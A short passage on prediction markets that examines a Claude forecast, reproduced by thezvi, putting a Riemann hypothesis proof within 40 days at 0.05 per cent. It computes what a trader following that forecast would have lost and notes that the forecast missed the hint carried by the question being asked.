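An AI forecast of the date of the Riemann proof was even further off than the human ones. In an example that thezvi reproduces, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent and dismissed anything above 0.5 per cent as badly miscalibrated. Treating the Metaculus date of 2035 as a 50 per cent chance of a proof by then, with the same chance every day, gives about 0.9 per cent for 40 days. With the liquidity parameter b at 100 dollars, a trader who followed Claude and lowered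 the price from 0.009 to 0.0005 could have gained at most 85 cents, and would have lost 289 dollars when the proof came.

According to thezvi, Claude's forecast didn't consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. Human traders often pick up such hints from rumours or from sudden interest in an obscure question, but an AI trader given only the text of a contract would miss them. One forecast is too little evidence to conclude that Claude is generally worse than people at questions like this.
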